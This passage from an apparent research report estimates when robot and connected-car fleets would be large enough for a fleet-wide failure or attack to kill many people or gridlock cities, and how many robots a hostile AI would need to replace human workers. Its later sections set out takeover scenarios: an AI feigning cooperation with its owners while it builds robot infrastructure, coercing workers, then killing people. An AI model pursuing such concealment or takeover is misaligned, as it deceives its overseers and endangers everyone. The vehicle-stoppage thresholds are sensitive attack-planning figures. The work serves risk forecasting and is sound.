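| One death per 17 machines | 1.4 billion | After 2050 | Implausible, as it is nearly as many as all cars today |

These dates are early because Roland Berger is among the most optimistic forecasters. Goldman Sachs' figures imply that about 19 million humanoids will have shipped by the end of 2035, while Interact Analysis' figures imply fewer than 3 million. If the number of robotaxis doubles every two years instead of every year, it will not reach 83 million until about 2051.

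Killing 10 percent of humanity would take 830 million machines even if each one killed a person. The humanoid robot fleet would reach that size in the late 2040s in Roland Berger's optimistic case and after 2050 in its baseline case.

Countries with many robots could cross their own thresholds sooner. If China kept about 80 percent of the world's humanoids, close to its current share, Roland Berger's forecasts imply it would have 14 million between 2033 and 2035, or one for every hundred people. In the United States, the threshold could first be crossed through Tesla's planned software update. Five to six million Teslas have the newer computer, and 1 percent of Americans is 3.4 million people, but many of the cars are abroad, and the update may reach only some of them. One death per car would also be thousands of times the rate implied by Consumer Watchdog's guess.

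All these dates assume that one failure or attack would affect every machine of its kind at once, whoever made it. If the largest maker controlled 30 percent of all humanoids, similar to AgiBot's share in the third quarter of 2026, it would not control 83 million until about 2040 to 2045.

### What happens if cars stop

If many cars stopped where they were, they could cause harm without hitting anyone, by blocking ambulances, fire engines and food deliveries. Vivek and colleagues, physicists mostly from the Georgia Institute of Technology, modelled this for Manhattan in 2019.

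The researchers first simulated traffic on a three-lane road and stopped some of the cars at random. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of the simulations, mostly because the stopped cars happened to stand across all the lanes, too close together for another car to pass between them. A road blocked this way closes suddenly, whereas an ordinary jam builds up behind an obstacle.

The researchers then calculated the chance of such a blockage for every street in Manhattan, used it to mark each street as open or closed, and checked which junctions a driver could still reach. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, most of the network stayed connected. At about 13, it broke into separate pieces of similar size, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Above about 20, almost every road was blocked.

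Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10 percent of what Manhattan's streets can hold bumper to bumper, or 30 percent of the cars on the road in moderate traffic. The four largest carmakers each had about 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, the city had a more than 40 percent chance of fragmenting if all of one maker's cars stopped during rush hour, and a more than 95 percent chance if two makers' cars did. If 20 separate networks each served 5 percent of the connected cars, the failure of any one would fragment the city less than 10 percent of the time.

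The geometry seems sound, since the formula also worked on recorded positions of real cars. The rest of the model is harder to check because nothing like this has happened. New York's records show at most about 30 accidents at the same time, far too few to test it. The calculation for individual carmakers also assumes that all of a maker's cars are connected, though many older ones have no data link. The model stops at the moment of the blockage, so it doesn't show how quickly drivers and tow trucks could clear the streets.

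A follow-up, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), also accounted for jams spreading outwards from blocked vehicles, which suggests that fewer stopped cars could cause serious disruption. It acknowledged that little data exists on how an attack would affect a car's functions.

Neither study estimates deaths, but a rough comparison suggests that a blocked city would fall far short of the thresholds. Slightly less than 1 percent of Americans die in an ordinary year. If a nationwide standstill doubled the death rate for a week, it would kill less than 0.02 percent of the population. At that rate, it would have to last more than a year to kill 1 percent.

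### How soon a long halt would cost lives

A halt to deliveries could be deadlier than that if it lasted long enough to cause hunger. The American Trucking Associations, an industry lobby group, estimated in 2006 that if all lorries stopped, hospitals would begin to run short of basic supplies within about a day and food shortages would develop within days. These times may be too short, because the group wanted to show how important lorries are. In September 2000, protesters in Britain blockaded fuel depots for about a week. Most petrol stations ran dry and hospitals cancelled operations, but there was no mass loss of life.

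The siege of Leningrad suggests that mass starvation takes months rather than weeks. German forces cut the city's land routes in September 1941, and deaths from hunger became widespread towards the end of that year. Hundreds of thousands of people eventually died, far more than 1 percent of the population. But an army was keeping food out, whereas after a software failure people would be free to repair vehicles, clear roads and carry food by other means.

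They would also have many vehicles left, because about four in five of the world's cars have no working link to their maker. Passenger cars don't carry most of the food, and at most a few hundred lorries can run with nobody in the cab. Drivers could therefore keep most deliveries going, unless the same fault affected ordinary lorries with data links, which Berg Insight's count of connected cars leaves out.

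Turchin and Denkenberger worry that this fallback will shrink, because transport, power generation and food production increasingly can't run without computers. They think a large enough failure could lead to famine. If driverless lorries replaced most drivers, a country could lose both the drivers and the lorries with cabs that it would need to run transport manually. Today's driverless fleets are too small for that, and a forecast of their growth alone would not show when it might happen, since much depends on how many drivers and older lorries remain.

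The threshold for gridlock is much closer. If Berg Insight's forecast is right, connected cars will make up 30 percent of the world's cars by about 2029. Stopping that share of cars would fragment Manhattan's road network in moderate traffic. Some rich countries have probably passed that level already. But far fewer of these cars accept updates to all their software, and the 30 percent would have to include cars from many makers. There is no comparable date for deaths on the scale of 1 percent of a country's population, because the length of the halt matters more than the number of cars that stop.

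### Robots that replace human workers

A hostile AI that killed most people today would soon lose its electricity and spare parts, because people run the power stations, mines and chip factories. Some researchers therefore watch for when robots could do this work. In his debate with Cotra, for example, Lee gave a timetable for a fleet of 100 million or more robots.

A rough calculation shows why the answer could vary so widely. About 3.6 billion people have jobs. A robot that worked 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would put in about as many hours as three full-time workers. Replacing everyone would take:

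*3.6 billion ÷ 3 = 1.2 billion robots*

But an AI would need to replace only the workers in industries that supply its power, chips, buildings and machines. It would have no use for restaurants, schools or most farms. If the industries it needs employ 5 to 10 percent of all workers, which is a guess, 60 to 120 million robots would be enough. That is close to Lee's figure.

Both results assume robots as skilled as people, which today's humanoids are not. But an automated economy could rely heavily on fixed arms and self-driving excavators, so counting only humanoids could make the threshold seem further away than it is.

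| Robots needed | Roland Berger, optimistic | Roland Berger, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 2035 | 2038 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2040 |
| 120 million | 2037 | 2040 |
| 1.2 billion | About 2050 | After 2050 |

Lee's own timetable is slower. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all of a human's physical abilities to a fleet of 100 million. If someone built that first robot in 2030, the fleet would reach 100 million between 2040 and 2050.

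Scenarios in which AI speeds up its own industry give much earlier dates. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI kills most people in mid-2030, after robots have taken over the economy. At the slower pace its authors later measured, this would happen between early 2031 and autumn 2032. A fleet of tens of millions of capable robots by then would far exceed the published market forecasts.

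Researchers also disagree about whether the number of machines matters. An AI that needs people to keep its machines running has a practical reason not to kill them until robots can do that work. But it could still seize power earlier and keep people working through payment or threats, and an AI that misjudged its own needs might kill them anyway. The number therefore matters more for extinction than for a loss of human control.

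Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that cooperated with its owners would have an advantage over one that had to hide from them, and could keep cooperating until it had a large infrastructure of its own. In that case its robots would come from ordinary orders and factories, and people tracking fleet counts would see the growth but not the danger. Turchin adds that an AI with a large robot army would need less intelligence to cause a catastrophe, because it would not have to design or build anything first.

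In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. One of their main disagreements was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The number of robots matters more if it would, because an AI without other means would need machines that could reach people everywhere.

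Robots could also displace people without any violence. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a gradual version in which human labour loses its value, the population declines, and after about a century people are like an endangered species. No particular number of robots would start that process, which would depend at least as much on who owned the robots and how the income from their work was shared as on their number.
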